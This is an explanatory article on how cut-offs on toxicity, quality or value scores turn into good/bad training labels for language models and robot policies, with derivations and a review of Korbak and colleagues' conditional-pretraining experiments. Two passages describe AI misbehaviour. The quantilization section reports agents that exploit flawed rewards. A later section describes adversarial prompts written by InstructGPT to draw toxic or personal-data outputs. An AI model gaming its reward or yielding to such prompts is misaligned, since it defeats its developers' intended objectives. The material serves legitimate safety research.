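# How Thresholds on Classifier Scores Shape What Preference-Conditioned Models Learn

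## How a continuous score becomes a training label

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Most of that text comes from the web, so the model also learns to imitate insults, spam and broken code. Developers who want the model to favour some of the text have to label what they prefer, but no team of people can read trillions of tokens. Developers therefore score the data with an automatic classifier, choose a cut-off, and label the text on one side of it good and the rest bad. Robotics researchers do the same with recordings of a robot's movements. A preference-conditioned model trains on examples together with these labels, so that a user can later ask for the good kind.

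A *scorer* is a classifier or function that assigns a number, the *score*, to each piece of text or each action. The *threshold*, or cut, is the score at which the developer divides the examples between two labels. *Binarization* replaces each score with one of those labels.

### One sentence through the pipeline

The Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, may give the comment "You are an idiot" a score of 0.8, which means it predicts that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Both the example and this interpretation come from Perspective documentation that a user quoted in a query to Unitary, a company with its own toxicity classifier.

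Training methods usually use a reward, a score where higher is better. Higher toxicity is worse, so a text's reward is the negative of its toxicity probability, which makes the insult's reward −0.8. With a threshold t, a text x gets the label "good" if its reward R(x) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise. At t = −0.5, the insult gets the label "bad", while a comment thanking somebody for a link might have a reward of −0.01 and get the label "good". Tightening the toxicity cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 raises t from −0.5 to −0.1.

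Methods differ in how they use the label. *Conditional training* keeps all the data and adds the label as a *control token*, a special token placed before the text to show which side of the threshold its score fell on. The model is trained as usual to predict each token from the ones before it, so it learns what sort of text follows each control token. It still trains on "You are an idiot", but always after the bad token. At generation, the user or the software around the model supplies the good token first, and the model continues with the sort of text that followed that token in training. A whole document can share one token, or each sentence can have its own, as in the experiments in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023).

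*Filtering* applies the same kind of threshold and deletes the text on the wrong side, including the insult. Generation needs no token, because the model has trained only on text from the good side. But the model also learns nothing from the deleted text, which may include a sound paragraph on plumbing from the same document as the insult.

The label can also become a target for a *reward model*, which is trained on preference judgements to score outputs. The reward model learns to give the insult a 0 and the thank-you a 1, and its scores then guide the further training of a language model. The language model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so errors in the labels affect it only indirectly. Values of 0 and 1 are *hard labels*. A *soft label* would keep the probability that an output is acceptable, which is 0.2 for the insult.

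All of these uses discard how far a score is from the threshold. After a hard cut at toxicity 0.5, "You are an idiot" and an explicit death threat have the same label, and a sneer that scored 0.49 has the same label as a cake recipe.

Some schemes use a token for only one side of the threshold. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a tag that is inserted only into segments that a safety scorer marks as unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of the segment's length. Because there is no token for safe text to supply at generation, the decoding procedure steers away from continuations in which the model is likely to produce the tag.

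### Kinds of scorer

Toxicity classifiers are the most familiar kind. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and the service also scores narrower attributes such as threats and profanity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in language research. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which outside researchers will no longer be able to apply a published threshold such as "Perspective 0.5" to new text. The main alternative in the experiments on conditional training is Detoxify, a set of downloadable models trained on data from three public Jigsaw toxic-comment competitions, according to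 the model card for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*.

Quality classifiers score how useful a page is likely to be as training material. The best-known example comes from *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens and an educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. Llama 3, a large language model, rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A second model, which takes much less compute to run, was trained to reproduce those ratings and then scored the entire corpus. Its scores were rounded to whole numbers, and every page below 3 was deleted. Because the rounding came first, the effective cutoff was about 2.5 on the unrounded scores. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) still uses the same rating prompt and cutoff of 3, applied to German web text.

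A scorer does not have to be a learned model. For computer code, it can be a style checker that counts violations of a formatting standard, with the reward being the negative of the number of violations per character. A line with no violations gets a reward of exactly zero, the highest possible, so zero is a natural threshold of a kind that toxicity probabilities lack.

In robotics the scorer is a *value function*, a model that estimates from the camera images how well a task is going. The clearest recent case is *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Its value function predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, as a negative number scaled to lie between −1 and 0, with much lower values for failed attempts. These predictions are used to compute the *advantage* of each action,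 which is how much better or worse the robot did over the next stretch of time than the value function had predicted. An action whose advantage exceeds a threshold set separately for each task gets the text "Advantage: positive" among the model's inputs, and any other action gets "Advantage: negative". This is conditional training with movements in place of sentences. When a human operator takes over to correct the robot, the correction is labeled positive whatever its advantage, on the assumption that experts correct well.

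### Placing the cut

A developer can set a threshold in two ways. A *fixed threshold* is a stated score, such as 0.5, regardless of the share of the data it selects. A *percentile threshold* is the score that puts a stated share of the data on each side. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online conversations, uses both. It runs seven classifiers once at their usual fixed thresholds and once at thresholds that make each classifier flag the same share of comments as the study's reference labels. The study only measures text and trains no model on the labels, but a developer faces the same choice before training.

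The *good share*, written α, is the share of the data that gets the good label. A *strict* threshold gives a small α and a *lenient* one a large α, and α can vary widely on a single corpus. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used Perspective to score OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. About 2.1% of the documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, so a fixed threshold at 0.5 would give α ≈ 0.98. For one training set, the paper instead used a percentile threshold that kept the least toxic 2% of documents (α = 0.02), which put the cutoff at a toxicity score of 0.032. The good side could fairly be called "non-toxic" in both cases. FineWeb-Edu is nearer the strict end, with 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens kept (α ≈ 0.09).

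### Why two labels

Binarizing the score takes one comparison per example and two extra tokens in the vocabulary, and it doesn't change the training procedure. This simplicity matters a lot when the data runs to trillions of tokens.

Using a threshold also settles what to request at generation. A model trained on raw scores has to be given a number, and the right one is not obvious. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), which studies policies (models that choose actions) of this kind, notes that practitioners generally request a return, or total reward, above the theoretical maximum. They do this to push the policy towards its best behaviour, but no training example can have contained such a return. By contrast, a token that means "good" appears in training on every example above the threshold.

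A binary label depends only on which side of the threshold an example's score falls. Stretching or compressing the scorer's scale therefore doesn't change the labels, as long as the examples stay in the same order and the threshold moves with the scale. A scorer with otherwise unreliable numbers may be good enough if it puts examples in roughly the right order, even if it only separates awful examples from fine ones.

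In robotics, a label also lets the policy train on failed attempts as well as successful ones. Amin and colleagues point out that methods that weight each action by its advantage end up discarding or nearly ignoring much of the data. *ExToken* (2026), a later robotics paper, describes similar benefits and adds that the method avoids policy gradients, the standard reinforcement learning technique, which is awkward to apply to large models of this type. The team could also adjust the threshold. Earlier work had fixed it at an advantage of zero and then amplified the label's effect at generation, which can make a robot's movements aggressive at high settings. Moving the threshold before training gave good results more easily. These are practical reasons to try two labels first, but they don't establish that two labels teach a model more than five would.

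### Where the method came from

Control tokens were used before anyone derived them from thresholded classifier scores. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model of 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with "control codes". They took the codes not from a classifier but from what they already knew about each text: its source, its web address, or the star rating on a product review. A year later, Gehman and colleagues attached toxic and nontoxic tokens to a random sample of web documents, trained the small model GPT-2 further on them, and put the nontoxic token before each prompt at generation. This reduced toxicity only slightly. With 25 attempts per harmless prompt, ordinary GPT-2 produced something toxic at least once for 48% of prompts, compared with 44% for the version with tokens. Further training on only the least toxic 2% of documents lowered the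 figure to 23%. However, the two models trained on different documents selected in different ways, so the difference between them may be due as much to the strictness of the cut as to removing documents instead of labelling them.

Reinforcement learning researchers independently developed a similar idea. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on recorded games and simulated robot runs, with each action preceded by the total reward still to come, and at test time asked for a high total. They used the raw number instead of binarizing it. For comparison, they trained policies to imitate only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, which is filtering with a percentile threshold. On most tasks their model was competitive with the best of these policies. Korbak and colleagues later combined these ideas for language models by marking text, from the start of training,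 with one of two tokens depending on whether its score fell above or below a threshold.

### What decides the lesson

What a model learns from a thresholded label depends first on where the threshold is set, and the scores alone are not enough to find the best one. Chen and colleagues said their filtered policies were not a realistic method because the only way to find the best percentage was to train on each one and test the results. The FineWeb-Edu team also compared several thresholds, and chose 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and other tests. A different set of tests might have led to a different threshold.

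The share of the data on each side of the threshold matters separately. A good token attached to 98% of a corpus marks something close to ordinary web text. If it is attached to only 2%, it marks a narrow slice of that text, and the bad token covers a great deal of harmless writing.

A cut at 0.5 gives opposite labels to two comments that score 0.49 and 0.51, even though the scorer barely distinguishes them. If the score is the share of readers who would object, as Perspective's documentation takes it to be, then 0.5 is the point where readers are evenly divided.

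Finally, a score may not mean what it appears to mean. *"You" Is Not Toxic* runs Detoxify with a threshold of 0.6, taken from earlier work with Perspective, a different scorer. Unitary's staff suggested 0.7 as a starting point for the Detoxify models. Unitary's *How to select thresholds*, a guide to the company's commercial classifiers, warns that a score of 0.5 might mean 20% confidence in one category and 70% in another. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that FineWeb-Edu's quality classifier gives pages higher scores after they are reworded in the style of Wikipedia. On the pages whose scores moved most, human raters following the same instructions as the language model gave ratings that were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. Those pages were chosen as hard cases, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller. But with a threshold of 3,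 a page that the language model rates 3 and people rate 2.2 goes into the training set as educational.

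## The mathematics of learning from a thresholded label

Suppose a model had unlimited data and enough capacity to learn exactly how probable each text is after each control token. We can then derive the distribution of text it would generate with a few lines of algebra. No real model reaches this ideal, but studying the ideal case separates the effects of the threshold from those of a particular training run.

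### What the good token stands for

Write p(x) for the probability of a text x in the original data and, as before, α for the good share. Training pushes the model to make each text as likely as possible given its label, and with unlimited data the best solution is to match the true proportions. Bayes' rule supplies those proportions: the probability of x given the good label is p(x), times the chance that x gets the good label, divided by α. With a hard threshold that chance is either 1 or 0, so

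p(x | good) = p(x) · 1[R(x) ≥ t] / α

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Text below the cut disappears, and all text above the cut becomes 1/α times as probable as before. If one good text was three times as common as another in the data, it is still three times as common after the good token, whatever the two scores were.

Filtering at the same threshold has the same target, because deleting the bad text leaves exactly this distribution. Any difference between filtering and conditional training must therefore come from how real models learn.

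A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to apply the formula before the sentence is finished. After the good token, the probability of a next token is its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the sentence will end up good if that token comes next, and divided by the chance before that token was chosen. Suppose 80% of ordinary continuations of "You are an" end up above the cut, the next word is "idiot" 10% of the time, and only 5% of the sentences that start "You are an idiot" end up above the cut. The good token then lowers the probability of "idiot" from 10% to 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.80, or about 0.6%. To do this well, the model needs an implicit running estimate of how the scorer will rate an unfinished sentence once it is complete.

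*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) applies the same rule to written comments. The rule multiplies the probability of each response by the chance that a reviewer would comment on it positively. A mediocre response that sometimes earns praise stays in the distribution with a lower weight. A hard threshold is the special case where this chance is always 0 or 1.

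### How far the good token moves the model

The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The KL divergence of the good text from the original data is the average, over good texts, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the good token makes each text. Here that factor is always 1/α, so the divergence is log(1/α) regardless of the corpus or the scorer. A cut that keeps half the data gives a divergence of 0.69 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, and each further halving of α adds another 0.69.

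No other way of excluding the bad text stays closer to the original. If q is any distribution with no text below the cut, then

KL(q, p) = KL(q, p(· | good)) + log(1/α)

and the first term on the right is zero only when q is the truncated distribution itself. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used this property to define the ideal controlled model: one that meets a yes-or-no requirement every time and otherwise changes as little as possible.

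The mean reward after the good token is the average reward at or above the threshold t, E[R | R ≥ t]. Raising the threshold never lowers this average. But this is still an average, so a model asked for good text produces typical good text rather than the best text in the data.

The factor 1/α also limits the damage from flaws that the scorer does not detect. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an AI agent that picks at random from the top-scoring share of a trusted set of actions, which is the same truncated distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, choosing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of choosing from the whole set, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. Suppose 1% of sentences contain a false statement, which a toxicity scorer does not detect. False sentences can then make up at most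 1.1% of the good text when α = 0.9, but as much as 20% when α = 0.05, if all of them are polite enough to score in the top 5%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Agents trained to maximize the flawed reward exploited it in all three and did badly by the true measure. Agents that imitated only the top-scoring demonstrations did better than the maximizers, but they clearly beat plain imitation in just one task, with only the top 1% of demonstrations kept. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two, one of which was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. That guarantee limits how badly an agent can do, but it doesn't mean that a strict cutoff will help.

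### The bad token gets the remainder

Every text has one label or the other, so the original data is a mixture of the two conditional distributions:

p(x) = α · p(x | good) + (1 − α) · p(x | bad)

The mean rewards combine with the same weights. By the same argument as before, the bad text diverges from the original data by log(1/(1 − α)). With α = 0.05, the divergence is only 0.05 nats. The bad token marks everything except the cleanest 5% of the text, so even a model that learns it perfectly learns almost nothing about what makes text bad. With α = 0.98, the divergence is 3.9 nats, and the bad token marks only the worst 2%, which is much more distinctive.

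The two divergences also limit how much a model can reduce its training loss by using the labels. The largest possible reduction in average loss per text is the average of the two, weighted by α and 1 − α. That comes to 0.69 nats at α = 0.5, 0.20 at α = 0.05 and 0.10 at α = 0.98. If a model's loss is 3 nats per token, its loss on a 20-token sentence is 60 nats, so even the most informative label reduces it by at most about 1%. At α = 0.98, a model that predicted ordinary text after the good token would have a loss only 0.02 nats higher per good sentence than one that used the label fully.

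### A worked example with five bands

In this example with invented numbers, a corpus has a mean toxicity of 0.0204. Its sentences fall into five bands by toxicity, from cleanest to most toxic, and the threshold comes after one of the first four.

| Band | Share of sentences | Mean toxicity of band | α if the cut comes after this band | Mean toxicity of good text | Mean toxicity of bad text | KL of good text from original (nats) |
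|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.021 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.0008 | 0.50 | 0.00077 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.00265 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.0065 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.7 | – | – | – | – |

The most lenient cut, which excludes only band 5, provides most of the benefit, removing about two-thirds of the toxicity and requiring 0.02 nats. Excluding band 4 as well lowers the mean from 0.0065 to 0.00265 and requires another 0.09 nats. Excluding band 3 lowers the mean by a further 0.0019 and requires another 0.59 nats. The strictest cut, which keeps only band 1, lowers it by less than 0.0003 more, requires another 2.3 nats, and discards nine-tenths of the text labeled good under the cut after band 2.

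Under the lenient cut, which falls after band 4, sentences from that band make up 8% of the good text but contribute 63% of its remaining toxicity. The label doesn't distinguish these sentences from the rest of the good text, so the model doesn't learn to avoid them, and better training would only make it reproduce them more faithfully.

The bad column shows the opposite pattern. At the strictest threshold, text labeled bad has a mean toxicity of 0.021, almost the same as the whole corpus. At the most lenient threshold, the mean is 0.7.

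The best cut depends on how much toxicity the developer would accept to avoid one nat of divergence. If the developer would accept 0.1, the best cut is after band 4. At 0.01 it is after band 3, and at 0.001 it is after band 2. The cut after band 1 is best only if the developer would accept even less, about 0.0001.

### Truncation compared with smooth reweighting

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly uses this kind of price. The training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β is the price per nat. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the solution as

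p(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Instead of cutting, this formula reweights every text smoothly by its reward. A small β favours high rewards strongly, and a large β leaves the model close to where it started.

The two formulas treat differences in score very differently. Truncation ignores the order of the texts within each label. Reweighting keeps it, since of two equally common texts the one with the higher reward always becomes the more probable. In the five-band example, take β = 0.01 and treat each sentence as scoring the mean of its band:

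| Band | Original data | Good text, cut after band 3 | Reweighted, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 45% | 50% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 40% | 44.4% | 34.4% |
| 4 | 8% | 0 | 0.08% |
| 5 | 2% | 0 | practically 0 |

The cut leaves the ratio of band 2 to band 3 unchanged, while reweighting shifts it towards the cleaner band. Reweighting reaches a mean toxicity of 0.0023 at a divergence of 0.12 nats. Adding a penalty of 0.01 per nat to the mean toxicity gives a total of 0.0035, compared with 0.0037 for the best cut. Reweighting must have the lower total because it minimizes this sum exactly, but the difference is small. A well-placed cut captures most of the benefit here, while the cut after band 1 gives a total of 0.0305, which is worse than leaving the data alone.

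Reweighting also depends on the scorer's scale, as labels do not: doubling every toxicity score would change the reweighted distribution.

In Khalifa and colleagues' framework, both formulas arise from finding the distribution closest to the original that meets a constraint. Requiring every text to pass a test gives truncation, while requiring only that an average reach some value gives exponential reweighting. A threshold is therefore a more natural tool for a rule such as "no email addresses" than for a goal such as "somewhat politer on the whole".

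The two meet when the reward itself is binary. Give good text a reward of 1 and bad text a reward of 0. The exponential weight then takes only two values, and the share of bad text that remains is

(1 − α) / (α · exp(1/β) + 1 − α)

*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) derives this split for a verifier that marks answers right or wrong, and notes that some rejected text survives at any β above zero. With α = 0.9, rejected text falls from 10% to 3.9% at β = 1 and to 0.07% at β = 0.2. With α = 0.05, the same β values leave 87% and 11%, so a strict label needs a much smaller β to remove nearly all of it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) proved in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the result approaches the truncated distribution as β approaches zero.

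Korbak and colleagues tried reweighting in pretraining by multiplying each sentence's contribution to the training objective by exp(R/β). For toxicity, they chose β = 1 after tuning. At that value, a sentence that is certainly toxic still has 37% of the weight of a harmless one, and mean toxicity in the five-band example would fall only to 0.013. Consistent with this, their reweighted model was only slightly less toxic than a conventional one, and it also lost general ability. Because the published comparison is between a hard cut and a very gentle reweighting, it doesn't show which works better at equal strength.

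### Why asking for better-than-usual actions works

In robotics, a task's reward depends on a long series of actions, so it's less obvious that choosing the good label at each step will improve the outcome. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does under certain conditions.

The reference policy is the one that produced the data. In each situation s, it chooses action a with probability π(a | s). The advantage A(s, a) is how much better the final result is, on average, after action a than if the policy carried on as usual. Multiplying each action's probability by f(A(s, a)) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives a new policy. By the theorem, if f is bounded, never negative and never decreasing, the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

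The proof has two steps. First, within one situation, f never gives less weight to an action with a higher advantage. Weighting an average this way can't lower it, so the expected advantage of the new choice is zero or more. The same reasoning shows that the mean reward of samples above a cut is at least the overall mean. The second step uses a standard result in reinforcement learning: if making one choice by the new policy and then returning to the old one never lowers the expected return in any situation, then following the new policy throughout never lowers it either.

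Amin and colleagues restate the result in terms of an *improvement indicator*, a label whose probability rises with the advantage. Training on the label and then asking for "positive" multiplies each action's probability by its chance of getting that label, which serves as f. A threshold on the advantage, where this chance jumps from 0 to 1, and a gradually rising curve both qualify because neither ever decreases. The theorem therefore applies to any such label and doesn't favour one threshold over another.

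Conditioning on a thresholded label is guaranteed to improve on the original policy only if the label follows the true advantage, which is an average over everything that might happen next. A single outcome also depends on luck. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between a safe action that always earns 1 and a gamble that earns 5 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its average is 0.75. If the developer labels individual outcomes good when they exceed 2, only winning gambles get the label. A model conditioned on that label gambles every time and earns 0.5 on average, which is worse than the policy that produced the data.

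*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) describes a related problem in a search method that repeatedly keeps the top-scoring percentage of candidates. When scores are noisy, the method optimizes a quantile of the results instead of their mean. A value function helps because it replaces some of the noisy rewards with a prediction. For example, when Amin and colleagues fine-tune on a task, they count actual rewards for only the next 50 steps and use the value function for the rest.

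The theorem also assumes that in every situation some action can earn the "positive" label. If a robot has already dropped the cup, there may be no action that clears the threshold. The formula then divides by zero, and the model's behavior when conditioned on "positive" depends on how it generalizes from other situations.

### Sharpening a label after training

A developer can strengthen the effect of a label without retraining the model. The technique, *classifier-free guidance*, comes from image generation. It needs a model that can work both with the label and without it, so the developer omits the label from some of the training examples: 10% of them in Frans and colleagues' experiments and 30% in Amin and colleagues'. At generation, the two sets of probabilities are combined as

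p(x) · [p(x | good) / p(x)]^w

and rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent w sets the strength of the guidance. (Amin and colleagues call it β, but it isn't the penalty β from the previous formulas.) At w = 0 the label has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is ordinary conditional generation. Above 1, the formula exaggerates the difference that the label makes.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is the chance that x gets the good label, divided by α. Guidance therefore raises that chance to the power w. If two equally common actions get the good label 90% and 60% of the time, ordinary conditioning chooses them in the ratio 60 to 40. The ratio becomes 69 to 31 with w = 2 and 88 to 12 with w = 5. If f never decreases, neither does f^w, so the improvement theorem applies at any strength.

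*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the same kind of exponent for text, multiplying the probability of a chain of reasoning by a power of a verifier's score. If the verifier is calibrated, so that its score is the true chance that the chain is correct, an exponent of 1 gives exactly the distribution of correct chains. Larger exponents concentrate probability on the chains with the highest scores.

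With a hard threshold, the probability of the good label is either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. Frans and colleagues note that the exponent should therefore make no difference in theory, yet they found that varying it still improved performance. This is likely because the model applies guidance before it has finished an action. Their models start from random noise and refine it gradually, and while an action is still half noise, it could end up on either side of the threshold. The probability of the good label is then between 0 and 1, so the exponent changes it. The same applies to a language model halfway through a sentence, because the rest of the sentence can still affect the label.

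Frans and colleagues also tested guidance on simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, conditioning the policy on a goal instead of a thresholded label. Raising w from 1 to 3 increased the success rate from 4% to 30% in one giant maze and from 13% to 37% in a cube-moving task with camera input. On some other tasks, success stayed flat or fell slightly. Performance generally rose with w but sometimes declined beyond a certain point, probably because the policy had moved too far from its data. The theory assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and the tests were all in simulation. Amin and colleagues used moderate guidance strengths on real robots, for example 1.5 to 2.5.

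### Where real models depart from the ideal

In practice, training data is limited, and the threshold determines how it is divided between the two labels. Korbak and colleagues trained on 3.32 billion tokens. If sentences in every score band were equally long, a cut with α = 0.05 would label 166 million tokens as good. A conditioned model can still learn grammar and facts from the other 95%, because the same parameters handle both labels. A model trained only on the good data would have to go through those 166 million tokens 20 times to use the same training budget.

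The training method also affects which errors a model makes. Conditional training and filtering both penalize a model heavily for giving too little probability to good text that appears in the data, but only lightly for producing some bad text. If 2% of a model's output after the good token is bad, the loss rises by about 0.02 nats per text. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tends to do the opposite, penalizing bad output but only weakly penalizing the loss of whole kinds of good text. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety in models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems to this tendency. Using a method that can be adjusted between the two extremes, they trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Settings close to reinforcement learning gave the most reliable single attempts, while settings at the other end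 solved the most theorems when the model had 256 attempts at each.

What the model learns also depends on whether labels apply to documents or to sentences. Consider a document with 19 sentences that score 0.005 for toxicity and one insult that scores 0.8. Its average score is 0.045, so a document-level threshold of 0.5 labels it good, and the model learns that insults can follow the good token. Sentence-level labels put the bad token directly before the insult. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence or line worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

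With sentence-level labels, the divergence adds up over a document, which the five-band table does not show. If sentences were independent, the share of 20-sentence documents made up entirely of good sentences would be 67% at α = 0.98, 12% at α = 0.9, and about one in a million at α = 0.5. Real toxicity comes in clusters, so entirely clean documents are more common than this, but a model conditioned to produce good sentences throughout can still end up far from any document in its training data. Korbak and colleagues' procedure for toxicity also creates a mismatch between training and generation. Nearly every training sentence had its own token, but at generation they supplied one good token at the start and blocked both the good and bad tokens from then on, so later sentences had no label of their own.

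Finally, a prompt can conflict with the token. In the ideal formula, α becomes the share of good continuations for that prompt. A corpus might have α = 0.98 overall but only 0.2 after a hostile opening, and the good token then has to move the model by 1.6 nats instead of 0.02. An ideal learner would make this larger shift without error, but a real one has few examples of a hostile opening followed by a civil sentence, and the prompt itself is evidence that more hostility is coming.

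Korbak and colleagues tested this with prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, wrote the prompts over ten rounds, building on those that had worked best so far. Each prompt came after the good token, so an insulting prompt appeared where training had put only text from the good side of the threshold. The most effective prompts drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from a conventionally trained model and about 0.16 from the conditionally trained one. The token still had a large effect, but 0.16 is more than a hundred times the conditional model's unprompted average of 0.0011. The replies were still getting more toxic after the tenth round.

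## Thresholds in conditional pretraining experiments

The formulas work with any threshold, but an experimenter has to pick one. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues gave the good token only to sentences that Detoxify scored at 0.00056 or lower, about 1/900 of the usual cutoff of 0.5. One of the researchers later estimated that these were the safest 5% of sentences. The rest, most of them harmless by any ordinary standard, got the bad token.

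### The founding study

Korbak and colleagues pretrained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are best read as a first demonstration. Each model trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of computing power at that size. The text for two of the tasks came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other documents. The third task used Python files from GitHub.

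In the toxicity task, Detoxify scored each sentence. In the personal information task, the program Scrubadub counted items such as email addresses and phone numbers in each sentence. In the Python task, the checker pycodestyle counted violations of PEP 8, Python's style guide, in each line. The conditional training threshold was zero for both counts, so a single detection or violation gave a sentence or line the bad token. This threshold can be strict because Scrubadub also flags the names of people, places and organizations, so a sentence that merely mentions Paris counts as bad.

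| Task | Conditional training: a sentence or line is good if it has | Filtering: a document stays if its average is below |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | a toxicity score of at most 0.00056 | a toxicity score of 0.00078 |
| Personal information | no detections | 0.000286 detections per character |
| Python style | no violations | 0.00236 violations per character |

Filtering needed different cuts because it worked on whole documents. A zero cut would have removed any document containing even one place name, so the filter allowed roughly one detection per 3,500 characters, or one style violation per 420 characters. For toxicity, according to the same author, it kept the best 25% of documents, and the model trained on them about four times to use up the training budget. The published comparison is therefore between two methods that were tuned separately and counted different shares of the data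 as good, and it doesn't show how they would compare at the same cut.

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same scorers used in training. Mean toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a 13-fold reduction, and it was still falling when training ended. They measured general ability by the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, or from a larger code model in the Python task. On toxicity, conditional training beat the other four score-based methods on both measures. On the other two tasks, no method beat it on both. Filtering was competitive and produced fewer style violations than conditional training, but it had the highest KL divergence on the personal information and Python tasks.

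Other tests of ability gave mixed results. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the conditionally trained models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity models averaged 72.1 with ordinary pretraining, 71.4 with conditional training and 71.0 with filtering. These differences are small given the variation between fine-tuning runs, but the other three score-based methods did clearly worse, with averages from 58.2 to 68.8. On HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining, when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Filtering did worst when coding ability was measured by distance from a larger model but best of the score-based methods on HumanEval, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on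 that distance.

Results from *unlikelihood training* suggest that conditional training can work with such a strict cut because the model still learns from the sentences below it. Unlikelihood training trains normally on sentences above the cut but lowers the probability of each token in sentences below it. For toxicity the cut was 0.00078, only a little more lenient than the one that put 95% of sentences under the bad token, so the training probably pushed the model away from a lot of ordinary prose. The resulting model resisted hostile prompts better than any other, but its accuracy on LAMBADA was very low.

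Korbak and colleagues also tested adding the labels later in training. They took models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training without labels and trained them on labelled data for the remainder, using the same thresholds as in their other conditional training runs. Models trained with labels throughout produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for models that got labels halfway through and 0.0023 for those that got them only for the last tenth. The threshold was the same each time, so its effect depends on how much of the training uses it.

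On average, the conditionally trained model leaked much less personal information than the ordinary one across the hostile prompts that the attack procedure found. But its worst listed prompt, a row of email addresses, drew 0.058 items per character, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model's worst. In the Python task, the worst prompts drew 0.71 violations per character from the conditional model and 0.41 from the ordinary one. Training with a threshold of zero evidently did not stop a prompt full of violations from eliciting more of them.

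### What the threshold ablation can support

In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues compare several thresholds for both conditional training and filtering. A figure plots unwanted content against general ability, with brighter colours for stricter thresholds. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each threshold, then chose the threshold based on the samples' scores and the distance from GPT-3.

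The paper doesn't tabulate the figure's data or list the thresholds the team tried, the good share at each, or the scores behind the points. For toxicity, the ablation shows that the team preferred the trade-off at a 5% good share among the cuts it tried, with this scorer, corpus and model size. A developer can't learn from it how much toxicity would rise at a good share of 50%, or whether 5% was clearly better than 10%.

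The choice is still surprising, because in the ideal case a very strict cut greatly increases divergence while making the text only slightly cleaner. An ideal learner with this cut would also have done terribly on the team's measure of ability, since most of GPT-3's opening sentences would presumably fail the cut and get almost no probability after the good token. Yet the trained model stayed closer to GPT-3 than any of the other score-based models did, so it can't have learned the cut as a sharp boundary. A likely reason is that sentences scoring 0.0005 and 0.0006 differ very little in wording. The good token probably came to stand for something vaguer, such as unusually bland text, so the strict cut increased divergence much less than the formula predicts.

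The experiment used Detoxify to label the data, help choose the threshold and score the finished model, so any consistent error in Detoxify would look like success at every stage. The 13-fold reduction is in Detoxify's scores, and people reading the model's outputs might judge the improvement to be smaller.

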